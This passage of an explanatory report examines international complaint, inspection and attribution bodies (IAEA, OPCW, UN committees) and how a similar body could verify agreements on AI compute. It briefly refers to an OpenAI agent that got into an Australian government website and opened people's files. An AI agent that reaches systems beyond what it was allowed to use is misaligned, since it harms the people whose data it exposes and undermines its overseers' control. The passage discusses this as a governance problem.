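The person must first exhaust national remedies, which normally means taking the claim as far as it can go in the country's own courts. A committee can waive this if the courts are plainly ineffective or unreasonably slow. The government then has six months to reply in writing, and the person can comment. In most cases the committee holds no trial and calls no witnesses. If it finds a breach, it publishes its "views", recommends a remedy such as compensation or a change in the law, and asks the state to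 report within 180 days on what it has done.

The views do not bind states as a court's judgment does. The Human Rights Committee maintains that states which accept the procedure must respond to them in good faith, but many governments treat them as advice. National courts disagree too. Sri Lanka's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the country's acceptance of the procedure was unconstitutional. Spain's Supreme Court, by contrast, ordered the state in 2018 to pay €600,000 to Ángela González Carreño, whose former partner had killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit that the authorities had allowed. The UN committee on discrimination against women had found Spain in breach four years earlier, and the government had refused to compensate her.

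In 2010 the Open Society Justice Initiative, a group of human rights lawyers, calculated that states had responded satisfactorily to only about 12% of the Human Rights Committee's findings against them. That figure is old and leaves out partial remedies, but nobody has made a convincing case that most states comply. The committee had a backlog of more than a thousand cases in the early 2020s, and complainants often wait years for an answer.

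One Human Rights Committee case is close to the problems that AI raises. In 2013 Mauritius began to require fingerprints on its national identity cards. Maharajah Madhewoo argued that this violated his privacy, and lost in the Supreme Court and then before the Privy Council in London, the country's final court of appeal. In 2021 the Committee found that the interference with his privacy was arbitrary, because the government had not explained how it would stop someone from copying the fingerprints off a lost or stolen card. The lack of adequate safeguards was enough for Madhewoo to win without showing that anyone had misused his data. This makes the case a useful precedent for people who object to an AI system before it has harmed them.

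### The cases side by side

| Case | Who may complain | Time taken | Force of the result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MH17 at ICAO | Any state party to the convention | 3 years and 3 months to a reasoned decision | Binding, but suspended during appeal | Russia denied responsibility and appealed |
| Starlink at the ITU | Governments | 3 years to a finding against Norway | The Board can urge but not punish | Norway and the United States stopped replying |
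| Myanmar at the ILO, 1996 | States that ratified the convention, conference delegates, the Governing Body | 4 years to Article 33 measures | Members asked to review their dealings | A liaison office in 2002; reforms from 2011 |
| Belarus at the ILO, 2003 | As for Myanmar | 20 years to Article 33 measures | As for Myanmar | Courts dissolved the independent unions |
| González Carreño at the UN women's rights committee | Victims, if the state accepts the procedure | About 2 years to the committee's views | Not binding | A Spanish court ordered compensation 4 years later |

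Governments that lost a case changed their conduct or paid when someone outside the body, such as a national court, had a reason to press them, or when they wanted something themselves. But outside pressure is not always enough, since Belarus gave up its trade preferences rather than comply.

### A complaint about an AI agent

None of these procedures would help Australia with the OpenAI agent that got into one of its government websites. ICAO's Council hears disputes about aviation, and the ITU's Board deals with radio. An Australian whose file the agent had opened could not complain to the Human Rights Committee about the United States, because the United States has not accepted the committee's complaints procedure. UN human rights experts could write to OpenAI but could not issue a ruling.

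A procedure for such cases would first need a clear rule. Norway could argue for years about what "to the maximum extent possible" required, whereas the effect of a missile on an airliner is not in dispute. An AI rule might require a state to make its developers report an intrusion within 72 hours and shut down the agent responsible. It would also have to make one state responsible for each model. Otherwise the developer's home country, the country hosting the data centre and the country of the customer who launched the agent could each blame the others, much as the Board went back and forth over the United States.

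Evidence would be harder to get than in the MH17 case, where investigators could examine wreckage, photographs and intercepted calls. An AI agent's activity logs usually belong to the company that ran it. The body would need a right to demand them, and a rule that if a government or company withholds them, it may treat the withholding as evidence against them. Developers would want their secrets protected, so the body might let independent experts read the logs without passing them to the complaining state.

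An AI body would also have to be much faster. The MH17 and Starlink cases each took about three years to reach a finding, and in that time a developer could replace an AI agent several times. The Human Rights Committee can ask a state to postpone an irreversible act, such as an execution, while it considers a case. An AI body could use the same power to ask a developer to suspend an agent until the body had heard both sides.

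As the Starlink case suggests, a state that censors the internet could use the procedure to complain that an open-weight model published in Europe helps its citizens evade its laws. If the body could apply only technical rules, it might have to uphold the complaint. Its mandate should therefore either exclude complaints about what people read and say, or let the body refuse a remedy that would violate human rights.

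A new complaints body would still have to persuade the states that matter to join. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association avoids this problem because it covers every ILO member automatically. Governments could likewise attach AI complaints to a body that the United States still values, such as the ITU or ICAO. It might then leave that body, or ignore the findings as it has ignored the Radio Regulations Board.

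The 2027 radio conference could show whether rulings like these fail because the Board cannot enforce them or because the rules are unclear. Norway says it has not acted because no text explicitly requires it to. If governments add that requirement to the regulations without a penalty, and Norway then has the terminals switched off, the Board needed only a clear rule. If Norway still refuses, governments will have to decide whether to let the Board suspend a satellite network's frequencies. The United States, whose companies run the largest networks, will have strong reason to oppose that.

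## Inspection: can a body check what a state declares?

The MH17 investigators gathered their evidence after 298 people had died. Inspectors try to find a breach before it causes harm, and supporters of an AI agency usually cite the IAEA as proof that inspectors can do this. IAEA inspectors have checked nuclear material for more than sixty years, and no state is known to have made a bomb from material while they were monitoring it. North Korea came closest when it expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and then extracted plutonium for weapons from fuel rods they had been monitoring.

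Critics reply that nuclear inspection worked because every weapon needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, which are radioactive and hard to produce. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone can copy, and the chips that trained it may do harmless work the next day.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material and gives the Agency the design of each facility that handles it. From then on it reports every change.

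Inspectors check these reports through material accounting. If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, it should hold 410 kg. If the operator measures only 408 kg, 2 kg is "material unaccounted for". The cause may be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft, and inspectors must judge whether ordinary error could explain the gap. That becomes difficult in large plants, because a 1% error in a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year is 80 kg.

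The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It also sets a target for how quickly inspectors should notice a loss. For uranium, the significant quantity depends on the content of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share.

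| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Less enriched and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Between inspectors' visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record who moves what. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

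Inspectors count and weigh items, measure their radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. The Egyptian news site El Balad, citing the IAEA's annual statement, reports that they carried out nearly 3,000 such checks in 2025 at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 190 states (191 according to Xinhua). Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days on site in 2023, an average of about eleven days at each of the 1,300 places they checked.

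The IAEA then draws a conclusion about each state. El Balad's figures for 2025 show how much these conclusions vary:

| What the IAEA could conclude for 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, with no sign of hidden material or activities | 75 |
| Declared material stayed in peaceful use | 95 |
| Declared material stayed in peaceful use, except at bombed sites it could not check (Iran) | 1 |
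| Material in selected facilities of the five recognised nuclear powers stayed in peaceful use or properly left safeguards | 5 |
| Specific items stayed in peaceful use (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 |
| No conclusion, because an outdated agreement gives inspectors too little access | 11 |

If inspectors find a breach, the Director General reports it to the IAEA's Board of 35 states. The Board can ask the state to correct the breach, and the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can then order sanctions.

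### How many drums must inspectors open?

Inspectors can rarely measure everything, so they take random samples. Suppose a store holds 100 drums with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants a significant quantity must empty five of them. If *N* is the number of drums, *d* the number it has emptied and *n* the number the inspectors open, the chance that they find at least one empty drum is

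P = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every drum they open is full.

| Drums opened out of 100 | Chance of detection if 5 are empty | Chance of detection if 1 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 10% |
| 20 | 68% | 20% |
| 45 | 95% | 45% |

Opening 20 drums may be enough to deter a state that has a lot to lose. The chance of detection falls sharply if the state needs only one drum, so how much inspectors must check depends largely on the size of a significant quantity. A state could also take 80 g from each of the 100 drums, for the same total of 8 kg. Each drum would then be 5% short, and a quick radiation check might miss the shortfall. Inspectors therefore do rough tests on many items and precise tests on a few.

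All this applies only to the drums on the state's list. If the state keeps five more in a building it never declared, *N* and *d* stay the same, and inspectors could open all 100 declared drums without learning anything about the other five.

### The programme inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Twice a year inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, checked the declared reactor fuel and found all of it. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb.

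After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered the country to give up any nuclear weapons work and gave the inspectors far wider access. An Iraqi defector had described some of the hidden sites. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying parts of enrichment machines, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July. It later emerged that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also planned to seize the declared reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could stop it.

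The IAEA's Board responded in 1992 by reaffirming that the Agency could request special inspections at undeclared places. A year later North Korea refused one, after laboratory analysis had suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it declared. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to detect microscopic particles that are very hard for an operator to clean away. By the end of 2025, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force.

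Even with these powers, inspectors need to know where to look. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2009, Western leaders disclosed another at Fordow, days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

### What the IAEA no longer knows about Iran

Swabs picked up uranium traces at sites Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not explained the traces, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

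Before the attacks, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. The IAEA then stopped its inspections and, by the end of June 2025, had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA (2025) reported in September that Iran had also stopped sending accounts of its nuclear material and updated designs of its facilities.

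Inspections in Iran partly recovered, but the recovery did not last. On 9 September 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors returned to many undamaged facilities. On 20 November, after the Board passed another resolution, Iran declared the agreement void, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published the text of Grossi's latest report. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and more nuclear sites came under attack.

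Grossi reported on 13 November 2026 that the Agency's inspectors cannot verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). At 60% enrichment, the first stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Agency aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within a month, but by the time of the report it had gone seventeen months without verifying the stock.

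Grossi wrote that the Agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that saves inspectors from starting again. If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever uranium Iran shows them, but they will find it much harder to tell whether that is all it has.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The only plant they have visited recently is the Bushehr power station.

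In February 2026 Iran told the Agency that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026). It has since argued that military strikes twice followed IAEA findings. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the Agency could not demand access until it condemned the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*. Grossi has said that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, but that a state may never suspend its safeguards agreement.

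Iran has a point about sending people into bombed buildings that may be attacked again, but that doesn't explain why it has not at least sent a written account of its uranium. Its other complaint should worry anyone designing an AI agency. A state that declares a site also tells its enemies where the site is, and if it expects them to bomb it, it has a reason not to declare it.

The Agency's Board was also slow. It had to report the June 2025 finding to the Security Council but delayed to give Iran time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). China and Russia, which both have a veto in the Council, voted against. After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions.

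Supporters and critics of inspection can both cite Iran. Inspectors detected old undeclared work, and it is publicly known that Iran is now refusing access. But the IAEA cannot say whether Iran has diverted any uranium, and it cannot force Iran to let inspectors in. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

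### A right nobody has used

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has a harder job than the IAEA in one respect, because ordinary factories make many of the chemicals it oversees, for products such as pesticides and plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and for peaceful industry. States declare the sites that make or use these chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors visit a selection.

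By July 2023, OPCW inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Their coverage of industry is thinner. The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241. Of the 200, 130 were for factories that make chemicals outside the three lists but could be adapted to make weapons. States have declared roughly 4,000 such factories, so at that rate inspectors would need about thirty years to visit each one once. They give five days' notice and normally stay for no more than a day.

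The convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. That state may get as little as twelve hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within twelve hours. The inspected state can negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

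No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A government that asks for one may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The accused state could also retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. Some diplomats think the threat of an inspection is enough to deter cheating, which is possible but hard to prove. Nobody knows whether a powerful state would admit inspectors within the time allowed.

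Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors doubted for years that its declaration was complete. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities allowed further inspections. Between March 2025 and the spring of 2026, inspectors visited 20 locations and collected about 6,000 documents, according to the OPCW (2026), and the authorities handed over more than 50,000 further pages. At least two of the locations may be sites that Syria should have declared. In Syria, as in Iraq, inspectors could properly investigate what the state had not declared only after the government had lost a war.

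### What inspectors could check for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent study of how states could check an AI agreement, separates checking declared uses of computing power from searching for undeclared ones. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. The checks are meant to work even against a state determined to cheat, without exposing that state's models, data or code.

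| What to inspect | What inspectors would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Compare serial numbers with sales and delivery records | Chips that never appeared in the records |
| Data centres | Measure power use and the traffic between chips | Sensors and software that can resist tampering |
| Training records | Repeat random parts of the training and compare results | Records designed to pass the test |
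| Evaluations | Confirm that the tested model is the one in use, then check the results | Keeping the model secret, and agreeing on the tests |

Chips are the easiest thing to count. If the owner of a data centre with 100,000 chips has secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers have a 95% chance of noticing. If only 16 are missing, the chance is about 5%. An agency would therefore need to set its own "significant quantity", the number of missing chips it must be able to detect. Under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, this might be the number of chips needed to reach the ceiling in a month, which is just under 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

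That number would soon fall. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as useful for a bomb today as it was fifty years ago, but if better training methods keep halving the necessary computation every eight months, then two years from now about 120 chips could do what takes 1,000 today. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller thefts with the same number of visits.

Data centres allow something close to material accounting. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform about 1.04 × 10²⁴ useful operations in 30 days. If the developer declares a training run of 8 × 10²³, another 2.4 × 10²³ is unaccounted for, which is 24 times the draft treaty's declaration threshold. The chips may have been idle for some of that time or trained a second model. Power meters could help inspectors tell the difference, because busy chips use much more electricity than idle ones.

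Training records can show whether a developer did the work it declared. During training, a developer can save copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals. Inspectors could then pick parts of the run at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next on a computer they trust, and see whether they get the same result. If the developer divides the run into 10,000 parts and falsifies 500 of them, inspectors who repeat 100 parts, or 1% of the work, have a 99% chance of picking at least one false part. They would need the complete records, or tamper-proof fingerprints of them, before they reveal which parts they will check.

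This takes far less work than opening 45 drums out of 100, and it gives supporters of inspection one of their best arguments. But the calculation holds only if inspectors recognise a false part when they repeat it. Identical computations can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to hide false results within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data written to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

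### What is ready and what is not

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could check compliance largely on its own once complete. One uses security features inside the chips, which could keep a trustworthy log of what they compute. Two use devices outside the chips, one with taps on the data that chips exchange and the other with sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

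Governments could start with the last three because they need little new technology. The defector's role in Iraq shows how useful one insider can be. But a state can threaten its staff or limit a secret project to a few loyal people, so Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these layers are. Rewards for informants can also make inspectors' work harder. After the United States offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, Iran said this could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy, and Grossi had to assure Tehran that inspectors would protect confidential information.

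The technical layers were not ready when the study came out in July 2025. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around them until researchers made substantial progress. Some current chips have useful security features, but a government would have to trust the companies that designed and made them, which would be hard for China when the designer is American. Devices outside the chips avoid part of this problem because both sides could inspect them before installation, and some versions would work with existing chips. Engineers would still have to build tamper-resistant devices and test them against people trying to cheat.

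Even an inspection system that works would carry risks. It could expose secrets, and one that can switch off a rival's chips would give its operator enormous power. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action and that inspectors should leave smaller computing projects alone.

Large undeclared sites are easier to find than small ones. With cooling, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city, so satellites and power records should reveal them. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Nuclear inspectors' best tool for finding secret sites is testing for uranium particles, which can stay on a wall for years. AI inspectors have no equivalent, because a chip keeps no trace of past work once someone has wiped its memory and logs.

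Critics are therefore right that an AI agency could not simply copy the IAEA's methods, but their argument is weaker for very large projects, which need buildings that are hard to hide and scarce chips that only a few factories make. An agreement that limited only such projects would be much easier to check than the draft treaty, which covers clusters as small as 17 chips.

### A test with people trying to cheat

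Governments could test how well inspection works before they sign an agreement. Two countries' AI safety institutes could ask a developer to carry out a declared training run in one of its data centres while a separate team hid a second run among the ordinary work. Inspectors would get the power readings, network data and training records, but not the model, and they wouldn't know whether there was a second run. After a few dozen trials, some with no hidden run, the institutes would know how often inspectors found the hidden runs, how often they reported one that didn't exist and whether any secrets had leaked.

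Inspectors would not have to catch every hidden run, because even a modest detection rate can deter a state that has enough to lose. Catching most of the runs hidden by a skilled team would answer the critics as far as declared data centres are concerned. If the team could evade the inspectors most of the time, an agreement that relied on their methods would give honest states false confidence.

Testing whether hidden sites can be found requires another exercise, in which one government sets up 1,000 chips somewhere on its territory and its partner tries to find them from outside. Britain and Japan could do this without the two leading powers, the United States and China. Those two would still have to decide whether to let inspectors in. They could start small by letting each other count the chips in one civilian data centre.

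## Investigations of alleged attacks and outbreaks

Inspectors compare what they find with what a state has declared, but investigators of a suspected gas attack or the outbreak of a new disease have no such declaration to start from. The government that controls the site may also be under suspicion. Governments disagree about whether a body open to all states can establish what happened and name whoever is responsible when a powerful state does not want it to.

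Russia holds that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attributing an attack is part of that power. On this view, a finding of guilt that rests on a majority vote is only the majority's accusation. Supporters of attribution, including most Western governments, answer that a body that cannot name a culprit protects any state that has a veto or an ally with one. Most of the evidence comes from Syria, where investigators tried both approaches.

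### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The General Assembly created the Secretary-General's Mechanism in 1987, while Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and the Security Council endorsed it the next year. Any UN member can report a suspected attack with chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The Secretary-General can then send a team to the site and must give the results to all members (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*). The Security Council has no say in the decision (Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, 2026), but the reporting state must offer convincing evidence that an attack may have taken place.

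The Mechanism has no permanent investigators. Governments nominate experts and laboratories for a roster kept by UNODA. In July 2026 the roster listed 649 qualified experts and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). The OPCW has handled alleged chemical attacks in countries that belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention since it opened in 1997. The Mechanism covers the few countries outside that convention, and it is the only international means of investigating a suspected biological attack. The Mechanism deals only with the use of weapons, so it cannot examine a state suspected of making them.

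### Five months to reach Damascus

On 20 March 2013, before it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Syria asked UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to investigate a rocket attack at Khan Al Asal, near Aleppo. It blamed "armed terrorist groups" and said that 25 people had died. Ban set up a mission the next day. France and Britain reported other suspected attacks. Syria wanted the team to look only at Khan Al Asal, but the UN insisted that it consider every credible allegation, and the two sides did not agree on terms of access until mid-August. An advance party spent five weeks waiting in Cyprus, according to the UN's *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013).

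The team reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of the city. Because the investigators were already nearby, they could begin work at the site within five days, during daily five-hour ceasefires. They interviewed survivors, took blood and soil samples and examined the remains of the rockets. Their report of 16 September concluded that chemical weapons had been used against civilians "on a relatively large scale". The UN (2013) sent this finding to both the Security Council and the General Assembly.

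The mission had strict rules of evidence. Russia reported to it that samples from Khan Al Asal contained sarin, and France reported the same of samples from the town of Saraqueb. The mission relied on neither report because it could not verify who had handled the samples on the way to the laboratory. It reached its own conclusion about Saraqueb after members watched doctors in Turkey perform an autopsy on a woman who had died after the attack, and laboratories found signs of sarin in her organs. The mission investigated seven of the 16 alleged attacks that governments had reported and concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five.

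The UN mission did not say who had used chemical weapons in Ghouta, since the Secretary-General had asked it only to "ascertain the facts". It had recorded the direction from which two of the rockets came, and Human Rights Watch traced those paths back to a Syrian army base. Some weapons analysts then argued that one type of rocket could not have flown that far. Without an official attribution, Russia could continue to blame the opposition.

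### The veto of November 2017

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russian and American support, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which could name the attackers. It blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for two other attacks.

Russia rejected the findings against its ally, and in late 2017 it opposed proposals to renew the body's mandate. On 17 November, Japan proposed a 30-day extension. Twelve members voted for it, Bolivia and Russia voted against, and China abstained, according to the UN (2017). Russia's vote was a veto, so the mandate expired at midnight. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said he would accept an extension only if the Council first corrected "fundamental flaws" in the body's work. Egypt and Kazakhstan had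 also wanted better methods, but both voted for the extension to give governments time to agree on them.

### How a majority got round the veto

Eleven governments, including Britain, France, Japan and the United States, then took the question to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. Each member has one vote in the OPCW's Conference, which tries for 24 hours to reach consensus on matters of substance. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

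On 27 June 2018 the Conference adopted a British proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Abstentions do not count and about 60 states did not vote, so the 82 votes were 77% of those counted but only 42% of the members. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) sets out the new powers. OPCW staff must identify the perpetrators of any chemical attack in Syria that the joint body had not already reported on. Elsewhere, the Director-General can help to identify perpetrators only at the request of a state investigating a possible attack on its own territory.

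Iran argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW's staff no right to assign responsibility, and other opponents said that governments would first have to amend it. A single no vote can defeat an amendment, so if the opponents were right, the majority had used an ordinary decision to avoid a veto that the treaty gave to every member. Supporters pointed to the Conference's general power to oversee the convention and review compliance. The text also gave them some support, because it already requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report anything that might identify the weapon's origin. Their reading is reasonable, but the convention does not clearly provide for a permanent team to name culprits.

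Critics charged that the vote had turned a technical body into a tool of one side. Syria called the decision "politicized" and said that its sponsors had used threats. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* lists how each state voted. The 24 opponents were not all allies of Syria or Russia, and included India, South Africa, the Philippines and Botswana. Britain replied that attribution was not a matter of "choosing sides in big power politics" but of restoring a global taboo.

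The dispute soon spread to the OPCW's budget, which included money for the new work. In October 2018 the budget fell one vote short in the Executive Council. It needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the Council's 41 members, and received 27. The full Conference passed it the next month by 99 votes to 27, so the attribution work went ahead, but the budget no longer had consensus. Earlier that year, in April, the Dutch authorities had expelled Russian military intelligence officers whom they had caught near the OPCW's headquarters, preparing to hack its networks.

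### What the investigators found

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. Its first report, in April 2020, examined three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017. It concluded that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once, and that the chlorine cylinder had gone through the roof of a hospital, according to Al-Bab (2020). In five reports up to January 2026, the team attributed six attacks to the forces of President Bashar al-Assad, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. The worst was at Douma in April 2018, where chlorine killed 43 people whom the team identified by name. The fourth report attributed a mustard gas attack to the Islamic State group, which weakens the charge that the team was set up only to blame one side.

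The fifth report, OPCW (2026), describes an investigation that the team conducted mostly without access to Syria. On 1 October 2016 a helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a cave system at Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people whom the investigators identified. The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017. The investigators tested four explanations, including the Syrian government's suggestion that opponents had staged such attacks by planting an old cylinder and filming people pretending to be ill. They had laboratories examine the corrosion inside the cylinder, simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to see how it could have landed where it did, and compared the results with satellite images, verified videos and 53 witness statements.

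The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder. This is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that many criminal courts require. The team cannot convict anyone or compel a government to hand over documents, and the final finding that a state has broken the convention is left to the OPCW's member states.

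Critics of the OPCW have a better case over Douma than over Kafr Zeita. In 2019 someone leaked an internal assessment in which an OPCW engineer judged that the Douma cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from the air. The OPCW had left that view out of its published report, and Russia cited the leak as proof of manipulation. The attribution team later re-examined the question with outside experts and concluded that a helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The team published its reasoning, so other specialists can check the result, but the OPCW would have lost less trust if it had explained the disagreement itself.

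The investigations were also slow. More than nine years passed between the attack on Kafr Zeita and the report on it. Even after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government admitted the investigators, security and logistical problems kept them from reaching the town.

### Syria loses its vote and gets it back

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used at Ltamenah and any others it still had. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. No member had lost its rights in this way before. The no votes were down from 24 in 2018, so the first attribution report had at least not increased opposition.

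L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) called the penalty "largely symbolic". Syria began cooperating only after rebels had overthrown Assad's government. On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors. Syria had not met the original condition for getting its vote back, because the OPCW had still not resolved 19 of its 26 questions about Syria's declaration. But in November 2025 the Conference had allowed the Council to decide on the basis of progress instead, as Abdulghany (2026) explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Abdulghany, who heads a group that supplied evidence to the investigators, stresses that restoring Syria's rights does not affect the criminal responsibility of those who ordered the attacks.

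In August 2026, with the new government's cooperation, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). These finds support the OPCW's earlier claim that Syria's declaration was false. They are weaker evidence about who carried out each attack, because the new authorities have a strong motive to blame the old ones.

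### The harder case of Ukraine

Syria was a weak state with a powerful ally, but Russia, the state accused in Ukraine, is itself a permanent member of the Security Council. Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions filled with riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. In November 2026 Ukraine gave OPCW members a report on a September 2024 incident in which it says a Russian drone dropped a tear-gas grenade into a trench. Laboratories approved by the OPCW confirmed that CS, a common tear gas, was present, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. The OPCW also said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards.

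The OPCW's finding covers only the substance used, and Ukraine attributes the attack to Russian troops. Officials from 34 countries and the EU want the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. Its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, said Ukraine's report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). He also said Russia asked the OPCW for technical help in July 2025 (TASS, *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*).

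Russia has less influence in the OPCW than it had in 2018. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UNN's *Russia failed to secure a seat on the OPCW Executive Council*. Well over half the members preferred other candidates to Russia, more than voted for attribution in 2018, though critics can take the result as proof that the body has become partisan.

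The 2018 decision is much less useful where the accused government controls the territory. Britain is worried by reports of chemical attacks in Sudan, but in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* it could only ask Sudan to finish its own investigation. Sudan was one of the 24 states that voted against the 2018 decision.

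### Russia's complaint about biological laboratories

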